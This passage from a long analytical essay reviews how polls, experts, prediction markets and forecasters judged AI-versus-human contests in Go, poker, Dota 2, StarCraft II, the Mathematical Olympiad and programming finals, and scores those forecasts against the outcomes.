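| Too close to call | 10 | 9% |
| AlphaGo wins 3–2 | 5 | 4% |
| AlphaGo wins 4–1 | 12 | 11% |
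| AlphaGo wins 5–0 | 6 | 5% |

In the poll, 80 people (71%) chose Lee and 23 (20%) chose AlphaGo. Twelve picked the correct score, 4–1 to AlphaGo, but at least five of them voted after the match. The poll stayed open, and on 15 March, just after the last game, a member congratulated only seven people for predicting that score. Without the five later votes, Lee's share is 74% and AlphaGo's is 17%. Other people may have voted after seeing the first game, so Lee's lead before play was probably even a little larger.

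Other polls apparently gave results similar to the forum's. According to *Artificial Intelligence versus Lee Sedol*, between 75% and 85% of voters in nearly all polls backed Lee on the eve of the match, as did entrants to a Dutch prize contest with 106 participants. The blogger doesn't name the polls, so the range is hard to check.

The score a voter chose suggests how confident they were. If a voter thought Lee had the same chance p of winning each game, regardless of the other results, then 4–1 was more likely than 3–2 only if 5p⁴(1 − p) > 10p³(1 − p)², which simplifies to p > 2/3. At p = 2/3, Lee would win the match 79% of the time, so on this assumption the 64 people who chose 4–1 or 5–0 for Lee would have given AlphaGo at most a 21% chance. Some were surely less confident, because a voter who was very unsure of AlphaGo's strength might have thought 4–1 to Lee was the most likely score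 while also seeing a fair chance that AlphaGo would win heavily. The member who congratulated the winners had expected Lee to win 5–0 or 4–1, with what he called a big uncertainty about how much AlphaGo had improved.

The voters argued at length about that improvement. One member objected to the assumption that another few months of work would bring steady gains, because Go programs had historically made large jumps followed by long plateaus. He also noted that AlphaGo gained little from extra processors. Another member thought AlphaGo would reach about 13 dan by March and win 5–0 if it kept improving at a constant rate. If it levelled off, he thought it would reach about 11 dan and win narrowly.

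In the opening pages of *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, a member named Calvin Clark made a simpler argument for AlphaGo, that Lee would not get stronger by March and there was every reason to believe AlphaGo would. He added that DeepMind could test AlphaGo secretly online and study as many of Lee's games as it liked, while Lee had very few of AlphaGo's games to study.

### The forecasting sites favoured AlphaGo

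Generalist forecasters looked at the same public evidence and narrowly favoured AlphaGo. On 8 March, the day before the first game, the crowd forecast for AlphaGo was 65% on Good Judgment Open and 64% on Metaculus. Both had been fairly stable over the preceding weeks. The figures come from Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who looked them up in 2021.

The 98% that Good Judgment Open now displays dates from 12 March, when the question closed and AlphaGo had already won two games. Metaculus closed its question about any ranked professional on 1 March, so the 64% there must come from a separate question about Lee. Astral Codex Ten also distinguishes between the two questions, and says the forecasters thought it "moderately likely" that AlphaGo would beat Lee.

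A 65% forecast is only a modest success, since it still left Lee about one chance in three. More interestingly, the crowds disagreed with nearly all the top professionals about who was the favourite, even though the professionals knew far more about Go.

### Did superforecasters say 20%?

In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky said that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee, and that he hadn't disagreed at the time. (Superforecasters are the participants whom the Good Judgment Project, a research programme built around forecasting tournaments, identified as its most accurate.) Barnett flagged the statement as false, citing the 65% and 64% forecasts. He thought this mattered because Yudkowsky was using AlphaGo as an example of how AI progress surprises people, and the example was weaker if good forecasters had expected the result.

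Yudkowsky answered that both sites were open to everyone. He recalled that superforecasters specifically had given about 20%, and he linked to a comment by one of them. Barnett accepted that Yudkowsky might have meant a smaller group. He added that a fair number of people had entered 20% on Metaculus, but more than 80% of the forecasters there had given a higher probability.

Yudkowsky had told part of the story in a 2017 comment on Econlib, ten months after the match, so he did not invent that part for the later debate. He wrote that he had lost a bet of several thousand dollars against AlphaGo, and that he had been "betting with the GJP superforecasters". The comment implies that superforecasters favoured Lee, but it doesn't include a percentage.

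The superforecaster he linked to gave AlphaGo an even lower chance than 20%, starting at 10% and going down to 5% in the comment thread on Good Judgment Open. He thought there was a 65% to 75% chance that Lee would win every game. He ranked the forecast among his five most confident, out of about 50 he was working on. His Brier score on it would be 0.90. Another user asked him why he was so low when others were at 60% or more, but did not say whether any of them were superforecasters.

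One superforecaster is not enough to show what the group thought. It is also quite possible that Barnett and Yudkowsky are both right, because a few dozen superforecasters at 20% would hardly have changed the overall forecast of a crowd of several hundred people. Only the superforecasters' individual forecasts from early March could settle the question.

In the thread, the superforecaster argued that Fan Hui would be lucky to win one game in ten against Lee, yet had won two games against AlphaGo. He repeated Kim's view that AlphaGo would stop improving if it mostly played itself rather than top professionals. Like Schaeffer, he also cited the history of chess, counting nine years between a computer's first win over an International Master and Kasparov's defeat. He wrote that progress in Go might be faster, but that five months was "really ambitious".

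He explained that he would have put AlphaGo's chance at about 1% if it hadn't improved since October, and that his estimate of 5% to 10% allowed for improvement. So he thought five months of work by a large, well-funded team would add between four and nine percentage points. The comparison with chess doesn't support such a small adjustment, because AlphaGo had already been improving much faster than the chess machines did.

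His critic thought that DeepMind's own behaviour was evidence. The company had chosen the date and put up $1 million. If it thought it had only a 5% chance in March, it could have waited until April or May and improved the program first. The superforecaster replied that he didn't want to read too much into this. A forum member had a better reply to the same argument: $1 million was very little for Google, and the announcement alone had earned more than that in publicity. Another reason for caution was that Deep Thought's builders had been too optimistic about beating Kasparov. But DeepMind was forecasting a match six weeks away with a program it could test every day, so its confidence deserved more weight than theirs.

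Yudkowsky was impressed by AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui but still underestimated the program and bet on Lee. On the day the win was announced, he wrote on Facebook that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go and that its success was a warning sign about AI in general.

### From underestimating AlphaGo to overestimating it

Lee lost the first game on 9 March and the second on the 10th. Lynn, writing then, described the shock among Go players and quoted Lee as saying he was "nearly speechless". Lee played an unusual opening in the first game. Strong amateurs in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* guessed he wanted to take AlphaGo into positions it hadn't seen in training, and thought the plan had only hurt him. If they were right, he made much the same mistake as Kasparov, who had also chosen his moves to suit a weaker machine.

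Opinion then moved a long way in the other direction. Metaculus must have asked whether Lee would win any of the three remaining games between the second game and the third, which was played on 12 March. The crowd gave him a 25% chance, or about 9% per game, but forecasters disagreed widely, and Metaculus gives a range of 10% to 59%. If the question was still open during the third game, some forecasters may have answered when Lee was already losing it. They would then have been forecasting only the other two games, and 25% would mean about 13% for each.

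Good Judgment Open's closing forecast suggests that 9% was low even by the standards of the time. The forecast was 98% for AlphaGo, which left Lee a 2% chance of winning the match. He needed to win all three remaining games, so if the games were independent, his chance in each was about 27%. The comparison is rough, because crowd forecasts this close to zero often include old answers that people haven't updated. The games also weren't really independent, because Lee could have exploited any weakness he found in AlphaGo more than once.

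Yudkowsky also changed his view sharply. While AlphaGo was winning the third game, he wrote in a post carried by the Future of Life Institute that Lee was probably far outclassed by a superhuman player. Lee won the next day's game, and Yudkowsky added a note saying that he and a number of other people were surprised. He suggested that there might be a wider range of ability than he had thought in which a program plays partly above human level but has flaws that a person can learn to exploit.

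The fifth game was close until the end. According to Google, commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead, and Lee resigned after 280 moves. By the Elo formula, a 4–1 score corresponds to an advantage of about 240 points, while the Metaculus crowd's 25% had implied about 400. Five games are too few to distinguish between those two numbers, so Lee's win is only weak evidence that the crowd overestimated AlphaGo. Six forum voters had overestimated it from the start, predicting that it would win 5–0. One of them explained that his prediction relied on Lee continuing to underestimate it.

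### Ke Jie in 2017

In May 2017 AlphaGo played Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in Wuzhen, China. It also played a team of five Chinese professionals who could consult each other. The forum held another poll beforehand, in the thread *Predict AlphaGo on Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China* (2017). This time 46 of 53 voters (87%) expected AlphaGo to beat both Ke and the team. Three more expected it to beat Ke but lose to the team, so 92% expected it to beat Ke. AlphaGo won every game.

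Metaculus forecasters were just as confident. On Metaculus' *Will a human beat AlphaGo in 2017?* (2017), 181 people gave a human a combined 1% chance. That question was open from January to the end of December, so the 1%, like Good Judgment Open's 98%, may reflect what people learned from the games. Metaculus' *OK, fine, can FIVE human Go masters defeat AlphaGo?* (2017) was open for only two days, and its 17 forecasters gave the team a 15% chance.

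One forum member compared the 2016 and 2017 polls and joked that the voters had improved along with AlphaGo. Another replied that they'd had very little information in 2016, and that he had voted "too close to call" only because the poll had no option for knowing too little. His explanation is more convincing. In 2016 the voters had to guess how much AlphaGo had improved since it beat the 600th-best player in the world, whereas in 2017 they knew that it had beaten Lee 4–1 and that DeepMind had had another year to work on it. Even Lee had revised his view by then. According to a Korean news report that a member passed on, he thought he could beat AlphaGo if it gave him a two-stone handicap.

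## What did past results and betting odds miss in poker and video games?

Before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, Go professionals could study only its games against a much weaker player. Poker professionals had better evidence before their match in January 2017. Four of the world's best had beaten the previous program from the same university as their new opponent over 80,000 hands, and two of those four were playing again. The betting odds strongly favoured the humans, but they lost heavily. In video games, people also misjudged the second contest after seeing the first, sometimes by overrating the machine.

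### Claudico's loss in 2015

Both poker matches used heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, in which two players each hold two hidden cards, share up to five face-up cards, and may bet any amount up to all their chips. Luck affects a single hand so much that a fair test needs tens of thousands of hands. The organizers also reduced the effect of luck by dealing every hand twice with the sides swapped, so that one professional received the cards the computer held against another professional.

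Carnegie Mellon University's program Claudico played the poker professionals Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les in a Pittsburgh casino from 24 April to 8 May 2015. According to *Poker Pros Lead at Halfway Point of "Brains Vs. Artificial Intelligence"* (Walters and Watts, 2015), the professionals had been confident of crushing it. They finished $732,713 ahead in play money. Poker players usually measure such a lead in big blinds, which are forced bets (here $100 each), and the humans won 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands.

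The university's announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called this a statistical tie. Polk replied that he wouldn't call it a tie and that the humans had the edge (Crowe, 2015, *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI*). Ganzfried, one of Claudico's three creators, called it "a relatively decisive win for the humans", significant at the 90% level but not at 95% (Ganzfried, 2015, *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*).

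If the two sides were equal, luck would produce a lead this large between 5% and 10% of the time. That implies a margin of error of roughly 10 big blinds per 100 hands, so the humans' true advantage was probably between zero and 19. "Tie" was a poor description because, although the data could not quite rule out equality, the best estimate was still that the humans were better by about 9 big blinds per 100 hands.

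Tuomas Sandholm, the professor who led the project, also pointed out that the lead was less than 0.5% of the $170 million bet during the match. That comparison makes almost any poker result look close, because most of the money bet passes back and forth. Ganzfried mentions that Polk had once beaten another leading professional by 24.67 big blinds per 100 hands. With pots the size of those in the Claudico match, that lead would have been only a little over 1% of the money bet.

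When the match ended, several people made good forecasts of how long it would take for a program to play clearly better than the professionals, which turned out to be 20 months. Les, the only one of the four to lose to Claudico, had seen its predecessor play and thought the gains made in eight months were "huge". Spice and Watts took this to mean that a program might need only another year. Michael Bowling, who had developed a leading poker program at the University of Alberta, told Crowe's publication that it would take one to three years.

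### The odds against Libratus

Carnegie Mellon's next program, Libratus, began a 120,000-hand match on 11 January 2017 against Kim, Les and two new opponents, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"* (Spice, 2017) reported that betting sites were offering between 4 to 1 and 5 to 1 against Libratus, which implies a 17% to 20% chance of winning before any correction for the bookmakers' margin. Sandholm was the source for these odds, and other press reports seem to rely on him or his co-developer, Noam Brown. None of the reports identifies a betting site or the amount staked, so the odds may reflect only a few bets.

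Polk was not playing this time, but he had watched the early hands online. He told Aupperlee (2017), in *Rematch of brains vs. poker bots under way at Rivers Casino*, that he saw many of Claudico's strategies and expected the humans to win again. He said the developers would have had to improve the program substantially in the last year for it to beat the humans, which was "just not that likely".

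Many players had ranked Polk the best in the world at this form of poker, and he knew Claudico's play from 20,000 hands against it. Les was more cautious and said he didn't know what to expect. He compared Libratus to someone who had practised in Antarctica for years and was only now meeting other players.

### What had changed in 20 months

Claudico had a serious weakness in handling bet sizes. The full game has far too many possible bets for a computer to work out a response to each, so the developers gave Claudico a simplified version with only a few sizes. When an opponent bet some other amount, the program treated it as one of the nearby sizes. Ganzfried describes a hand in which, because of this, Claudico acted as if it had put about 7,000 chips into the pot when it had put in nearly 10,000. It folded with about a 33% chance of winning, although it needed only about 25% to justify continuing.

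Libratus largely removed this weakness. Brown and Sandholm (2017) explain that Libratus worked out a new response to the exact amount the opponent had bet, starting in the third of the four betting rounds and sometimes earlier. Claudico had recalculated its strategy only in the last round. It had also assumed that the opponent had been following the strategy in its own model, so opponents could exploit it by playing differently. Libratus mostly used a method that limits how much opponents can gain that way.

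The developers also had far more computing power. Claudico had used more than one million core hours (hours of work by a single processor core), according to Brown and Sandholm (2015, *Claudico*), and Libratus used about 15 million. But the extra preparation alone does not explain the improvement. In tests against Baby Tartanian8, the best previous program, the strategy Libratus had computed in advance lost by 0.8 big blinds per 100 hands, too small a margin to show a clear difference. When Libratus added the new calculations during play, it won by 6.3.

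Libratus could also correct itself overnight. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* quotes Sandholm as saying that, after each day's play, the system looked for weaknesses in its strategy that the professionals had exploited, then fixed the top three by calculating better responses to bet sizes they had used often. It mostly did not try to exploit the professionals' mistakes.

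Some of this was public when the match began. Spice's announcement described Libratus as two generations ahead of Claudico and gave the figure of 15 million core hours. Brown and Sandholm published the test results only after the match. Even the developers did not expect to win by so much. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold* quotes Brown as saying, "Nobody expected this, not even us."

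### Six days of hope

Libratus led for the first three days, but the humans recovered and were within $50,000 of it by the end of the sixth day. Les recalled in *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* that they were "feeling really confident" of winning. That night they decided to re-raise on every hand, an unusually aggressive plan. It failed badly, though Les and Kim thought they had also been unlucky.

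The close score was not a good reason for confidence. Libratus had played roughly 33,000 hands by then, and judging from the statistics of the whole match, the margin of error for a sample that size is about 15 big blinds per 100 hands. Libratus was ahead by at most 1.5 big blinds per 100 hands. A lead that small is about as consistent with a clear human advantage as with the advantage Libratus eventually showed.

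After nine days, Libratus led by $459,154, or about 9.3 big blinds per 100 hands. In *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player* (Spice and Allen, 2017), Chou admitted that he and his colleagues had underestimated it at first, and that each weakness they found was gone the next day. Over the remaining hands, Libratus won about 18.5 big blinds per 100 hands. The nightly repairs may have helped, but Kim also said that he had become frustrated and made big mistakes, and luck alone could explain an increase of this size.

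Libratus finished $1,766,250 ahead on 30 January, a win rate of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. Brown and Sandholm put the chance that this was luck at about 1 in 5,000. Polk called it "an absolute beatdown" and said that the humans had lost about 2.5 times as fast as Claudico had. They had actually lost 1.6 times as fast. His figure is close to the ratio of the total winnings, but the Libratus match was 50% longer.

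### Where Polk's argument failed

Polk started from the premise that Claudico was worse than the professionals. The evidence supports this, and he was right to reject the talk of a tie. Claudico's successor therefore had to be substantially better to win.

The failed premise was that such a large gain was unlikely in the time available. Going from losing by 9.2 big blinds per 100 hands to winning by 14.7 is a gain of about 24, assuming the two human teams were equally strong. The margin of error is about 13, so the true gain was very probably more than the 9 Libratus needed to tie.

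Polk had little reason to think a gain of 9 was improbable. Kim had beaten another top specialist by 13.87 in early 2015, so the gain the program needed was smaller than the gap between two leading humans. Les had already noticed how quickly the programs were improving. Polk also seems to have underestimated how much time the developers had, since he spoke of "the last year" when 20 months had passed.

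Seeing Claudico's strategies again in Libratus probably misled him as well. Some of those strategies looked bad to professionals but weren't. Claudico sometimes opened a hand by just matching the big blind, which poker books treat as a beginner's mistake, and Ganzfried reports that it seems to have made money on those hands. It also made tiny and enormous bets, as Libratus later did with great success. The two programs could therefore look alike in the early hands even though Libratus was much stronger.

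### OpenAI Five at Dota 2

OpenAI built a team of five neural networks, called OpenAI Five, to play the video game Dota 2. In the game, two teams of five players fight for control of a map, and each player commands one character. OpenAI (2018) announced in June that it aimed to beat top professionals in August at The International, the game's world championship, but warned, "We may not succeed."

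Generalist forecasters overestimated OpenAI Five. On Metaculus' *Will OpenAI Five win the majority of its DotA 2 matches*, 48 people gave a combined probability of 89%. On Metaculus' *Will OpenAI Five win the first of its DotA 2 matches*, 39 people gave 69%. OpenAI Five lost to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming and then to a team called Big God. The crowds' Brier scores were 0.79 and 0.48, both worse than a forecast of 50% would have scored.

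Forecasters of OpenAI Five's matches at The International probably relied too heavily on an exhibition earlier that month. OpenAI Five had won two of three games against a team that included former professionals, commentators and analysts, according to PC Gamer's *Watch OpenAI's Dota 2 bots square off against five top players* (2018). At The International, it faced active professionals under rules that were harder for the machine. Each team now had one courier, the unit that carries equipment to the heroes, instead of five, as gabhernandez (2018) explains in *Dota 2 pros defeat advanced AI, save humanity*. Even so, one opponent, paiN Gaming, was hardly the strongest test, because it had already been knocked out early in the championship.

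Eight months later, on 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five won both games against OG, the team that had won The International in 2018. The second game took about 20 minutes. Glaze (2019), in *AI program beats Dota 2 World Champions*, reports that many fans, players and analysts had not expected this result, but gives no probabilities, so we can't tell how confident they were.

Irpan (2019) notes that the match restricted teams to 17 heroes, a small part of the full game. But OpenAI had said beforehand that the rules would be similar to those of August 2018, so easier rules probably don't explain why the machine won this time. A weaker opponent might explain part of the win. OG were champions, but the esports writer Steven Rondina pointed out before the match that they had not yet qualified for any of that season's major tournaments.

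OpenAI also had information that the public lacked. During the broadcast, its developers revealed that OpenAI Five had won every unbroadcast game against several other teams in the previous six months, according to the news site Firstpost. Anyone forecasting from the public record knew only about the August defeats.

OpenAI Five's 2–0 win over OG is weak evidence that it was the better team, because it would have won both games a quarter of the time even if the teams had been equal. After the match, OG's Johan Sundstein (N0tail) said his team would "for sure" win at least one game out of five, and more with practice, and the result does not rule that out.

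### AlphaStar at StarCraft II

DeepMind moved on from Go to StarCraft II, a game in which players build armies and fight in real time while most of the map is hidden from them. On Metaculus' *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat of a professional*, the median date given by 258 forecasters was August 2019. The question resolved on 24 January 2019, when DeepMind revealed that its program AlphaStar had won ten recorded games against two professionals. The forecast was more than six months too late, partly because DeepMind had played the games in 2018 without announcing them.

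The ten wins also came with restrictions. AlphaStar could play only Protoss, one of the game's three factions. Its first opponent, Dario Wünsch, normally played a different one. PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best StarCraft 2 Protoss* reports that he rated himself in the top 1% of Protoss players but below professional level. Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, each lost all five of their games.

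Komincz then played one more game live and won. A forecaster who began with no view of his chances and counted only his five straight losses would have given him about one chance in seven, using the standard formula of adding one to the wins and two to the games. Those losses would have been a poor guide because he was now facing a different version of AlphaStar. Jeffrey explains in *A human player finally beat DeepMind's AlphaStar AI at StarCraft II* that the new version had to divide its attention more as a human does, and that Komincz found a weakness in it.

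OpenAI (2019) said that both AlphaStar and its own program had beaten good professionals in private and then lost in public. Private wins show that a system has improved, but they can make it look stronger than it will be under new rules or against an opponent who has had time to prepare.

By October 2019 AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of human players, according to Fortune (2019). That still left it well short of the top, since 200 of every 100,000 players would be better.

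Metaculus' question *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* allowed dates up to 30 November 2023, and it resolved as later than that. The final forecast, from 154 people, put 85% of the probability beyond the end of the range. That was a good forecast, but it doesn't show what people had expected in 2019. Whoever set the range presumably expected it to cover most of the likely dates. A quick win over ordinary professionals was a poor guide to how soon a program would beat one of the best, at least in a match that counted for the question. The result doesn't show whether programs were too weak or developers had stopped arranging such matches.

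### What the rematches have in common

Ganzfried describes an earlier rematch in a simpler form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The University of Alberta's program Polaris narrowly lost to professionals in 2007, and an improved version narrowly won in 2008. The table lists this rematch with the contests above and the chess contests. Several are rematches only in a loose sense, because the human players or the program's name had changed.

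| Program | First contest | Second contest |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Thought, then Deep Blue | lost 0–2 to Kasparov, 1989 | lost 2–4 to Kasparov, 1996 |
| Deep Blue | lost 2–4 to Kasparov, 1996 | won 3½–2½, 1997 |
| Polaris | 1 win, 1 tie, 2 losses, 2007 | 3 wins, 1 tie, 2 losses, 2008 |
| Claudico, then Libratus | lost by 9.2 big blinds per 100 hands, 2015 | won by 14.7, 2017 |
| OpenAI Five | lost to two teams, 2018 | beat OG 2–0, 2019 |
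| AlphaStar | beat Komincz 5–0, 2018 | lost one live game, 2019 |

Predicting that the previous winner would win again would have been right in only one of these six cases. In the four cases where a machine lost first and then won, its developers had made it much stronger between contests, while the best humans had probably changed far less. The gap shown by the first result no longer existed when the second contest began.

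The table exaggerates how often results reverse, though, because developers decide whether most rematches happen. A team whose program has lost will usually ask for another match only if it thinks the program has improved. After a machine wins, the series often ends, as it did for Deep Blue, so machines have few chances to repeat a win. AlphaGo did play another champion a year after beating Lee, and it won again.

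The selection gives reason to expect a machine that lost last time to do better in a rematch, but not necessarily to win. Deep Blue's builders had more than six years to improve on Deep Thought, but Kasparov still beat the new machine in 1996.

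## Have forecasts been better for contests in mathematics, programming, forecasting and sport?

In chess, Go and poker, developers mostly chose when their programs would play, but the International Mathematical Olympiad and the big programming finals take place every year, whether or not any program is ready. Forecasters therefore know the date and format long in advance and can check how programs did on the previous year's problems. Crowd forecasts made within a few months of these contests have been reasonable, but two well-known forecasters badly underestimated the machines when predicting four years ahead.

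### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the Olympiad

At the Olympiad, secondary-school students write full proofs for six problems, worth 7 points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours each. A gold medal usually requires complete solutions to four or five problems.

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky, who also argued about AlphaGo that year, looked for a question they disagreed on that would soon be resolved. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records the question they chose, which was whether an AI would win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of less than 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% probability to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of those Olympiads.

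Christiano worked out beforehand how much credit the winner should get. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would have given that outcome twice the probability Christiano did (16% against 8%), a difference of one bit. If none did, Christiano would have given that outcome 1.1 times the probability Yudkowsky did (92% against 84%), a difference of about an eighth of a bit. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would then trust the winner more by the same ratio. Christiano added that neither had thought very carefully about the question, so a smaller shift would also be reasonable.

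Christiano had been at the 2008 Olympiad, and his first reaction was that a gold medal by 2025 was out of the question. He raised his estimate within a week after looking up problems and medal thresholds, though there had been no new progress in AI. He later called his first reaction "a classic case of overestimating difficulty for tasks in your domain" in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the play-money betting site Manifold.

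Another specialist, who had won a silver medal in 2016 and served on the jury of a similar but harder competition, thought Christiano's 8% chance of an AI winning gold was too low compared with his 4% chance of one solving the hardest problem. The specialist explained that juries accept problems that many hours of routine calculation would solve, because students don't have the time to do it but a program does. In a good year, a program could solve the geometry problems by calculation, add the easiest combinatorics problem and one more in algebra or number theory, and win gold without solving the really hard problems. Christiano had also worried that a program could win this way. He thought it very unlikely that a language model would solve hard combinatorics problems.

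### The gold scores of July 2025

At the 2024 Olympiad, two systems from Google DeepMind together scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, explain that experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and that the computation took two to three days. To win gold under contest rules in 2025, a program would have to score higher and finish in nine hours.

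Manifold traders became less confident of an AI gold medal as the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) approached. The market probability was 58% in June, according to a list on Manifold's *When would AI first get a gold medal or equivalent in IMO*, and 45% on 12 July, three days before the first session. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) says that traders on prediction markets thought a gold medal unlikely, but 45% is only slightly below even odds.

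OpenAI announced on 19 July that its model had scored 35 points, and Google announced the same score two days later. That was the threshold for gold, which 67 of the 630 contestants reached, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Both models solved the first five problems.

Google's score is better confirmed than OpenAI's. Olympiad coordinators graded Google's answers by the same criteria as the students' and certified them, though they did not check the system or how it produced the answers. OpenAI did not enter officially. It had three former medallists grade each proof and counted a score only when all three agreed. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that a team can improve its apparent result by taking more time, submitting the best of many attempts, or silently withdrawing after a failure. Silent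 withdrawal matters particularly to forecasters, because the public would hear only about the successes.

Both scores seem to meet the terms Christiano published before the contest, under which he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. Yudkowsky therefore earned his bit, but both forecasts were poor, with Brier scores of 0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano, against 0.30 for the traders' last-minute 45%. The market had also beaten both men at the start. A trader commenting on Christiano's post reported pushing it from 58% down to 40%, which was still two and a half times Yudkowsky's figure. Another commenter noticed that the new market behaved oddly, so those early prices may reflect only a handful of people.

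Christiano also expected the wrong kind of program. He had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover would win gold in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough. Instead, general language models won it by writing proofs in ordinary prose, in a year when gold required 35. His 4% forecast for a program solving the hardest problem held up better, because neither model solved problem 6.

People inside the field had made similar mistakes. In 2021, Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, forecast that by July 2025 AI would solve 30% of MATH, a set of much easier competition problems. He thought everyone else was too optimistic.

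The July results did not count as a gold medal in every market or forecasting question, so a trader who correctly predicted them could still lose a bet. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* shows a real-money market with about $1 million in bets, which depended on confirmation by either of two bodies with their own prizes for an AI gold medal. Traders eventually paid a tenth of a cent for a "Yes" share that would be worth $1 if it won. On Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), the median date was 2026 in March 2025 and still August 2026 after the July results, because neither winning model was open-source.

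### Perfect scores in 2026

After July 2025, only problem 6 separated the best models from a perfect score. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews its author's mid-January forecasts, including a chance of about 80% that an AI would solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad. Manifold's market *Perfect score achieved by an AI model in the International Math Olympiad* stood at 62% on 22 February, and one trader found it strange that the price had stayed between 60% and 70% for a year.

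Some of the traders on that market were AI programs. One bet against a perfect score because it judged problems 3 and 6 to be the kind that AI systems struggle with. It also mistook DeepMind's 2024 score of 28 points, which earned a silver medal, for a gold. Like Hyatt on passed pawns in chess, it assumed that the next programs would share a weakness of existing ones.

Two Chinese companies claimed that their AI systems scored the full 42 points at the July 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai. The systems were dots-note-3.0, a model from RedNote, which runs the social network Xiaohongshu, and Huawei's Celia. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* also reports that seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

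These scores are less clearly official than Google's 2025 score, which the Olympiad's president publicly confirmed. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) quotes no such confirmation for RedNote. According to *Az AI megnyerte a matematikai diákolimpiát* (Infostart, 2026), the companies said that they received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit their answers within a time limit. RedNote also said that the organizers had graded its answers and that no human had intervened.

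Even so, AI systems had probably reached that level. Deedy Das, an investor, reported that he gave the same problems to four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and that each scored 42. No official graders checked those answers, but it would be surprising if all six claims were wrong. If the claims are broadly right, the 62% forecast scores 0.14 and the 80% forecast 0.04.

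### A human win in Tokyo, then a heavy defeat

The AtCoder World Tour Finals bring a dozen of the world's best competitive programmers to Tokyo. In the heuristic division, contestants work on one problem with no known perfect solution, and the best approximate answer wins. On 16 July 2025, an OpenAI model competed in the ten-hour final as an exhibition entrant. AtCoder (2025) announced the match on Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers. One reader asked which model OpenAI would bring, but nobody in the thread predicted a winner.

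Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the company's agent came 21st among about 1,000 people in one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests in May. This public result was a reason to expect OpenAI's entry to do well, but not enough to make it the favourite against the finalists.

Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho who had once worked at OpenAI, won the contest. He beat OpenAI's model by 9.5%, with about 1.81 trillion points to 1.65 trillion, according to Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the model had led for most of the contest. Dębiak wrote that humanity had prevailed "(for now!)". He described himself as "barely alive" at the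 end, having slept about ten hours in the previous three days.

His win is easy to overinterpret, because the humans needed only one finalist to finish ahead of the model, which was the only machine entered. The model finished ahead of every other human finalist, so it would probably have beaten most of them one-on-one.

Machines did very well in other programming contests that year. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC World Finals, a championship for university teams, while no human team solved more than 11. GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems, and an experimental OpenAI model solved the last and hardest on its ninth submission. Sakana AI also won one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests between AtCoder's 2025 and 2026 finals.

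At the 2026 finals, OpenAI won both divisions. The organizers had chosen a heuristic problem meant to favour humans, and offered 600,000 yen to anyone who finished first and beat the AI. Dębiak said OpenAI's system had "completely demolished" the human competitors, and guessed they would have needed at least a few more days to match its score. In the algorithmic division, where answers must be exact, the system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, compared with 4,300 for the best human.

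The closest thing to a forecast from the developers was too optimistic about speed. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the broadcast that he had expected the system to solve every problem. In tests on earlier contests it had usually needed less than an hour, but this time it took about three hours to solve the fourth problem and solved the fifth only after he had left the broadcast. He also said that OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier, which outsiders had no way of knowing.

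The heuristic final reversed the earlier result, as rematches in poker, chess and video games had done. If it is included, predicting that the previous winner would win again would have been right in one case out of seven.

Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022) gives a numerical forecast for one programming milestone, a gold medal at the informatics olympiad. In December 2024 the median date was February 2026. The question resolved on 3 February 2025, when the median was November 2025. Measured against the resolution date, the December forecast was a year too late. However, the resolution cannot have been based on a live medal, because OpenAI's system had narrowly missed a bronze at the 2024 olympiad. It reached gold level in live competition in the summer of 2025, ranking sixth against 330 people. Measured against that result, the December forecast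 was about half a year too late.

### Can machines forecast better than forecasters?

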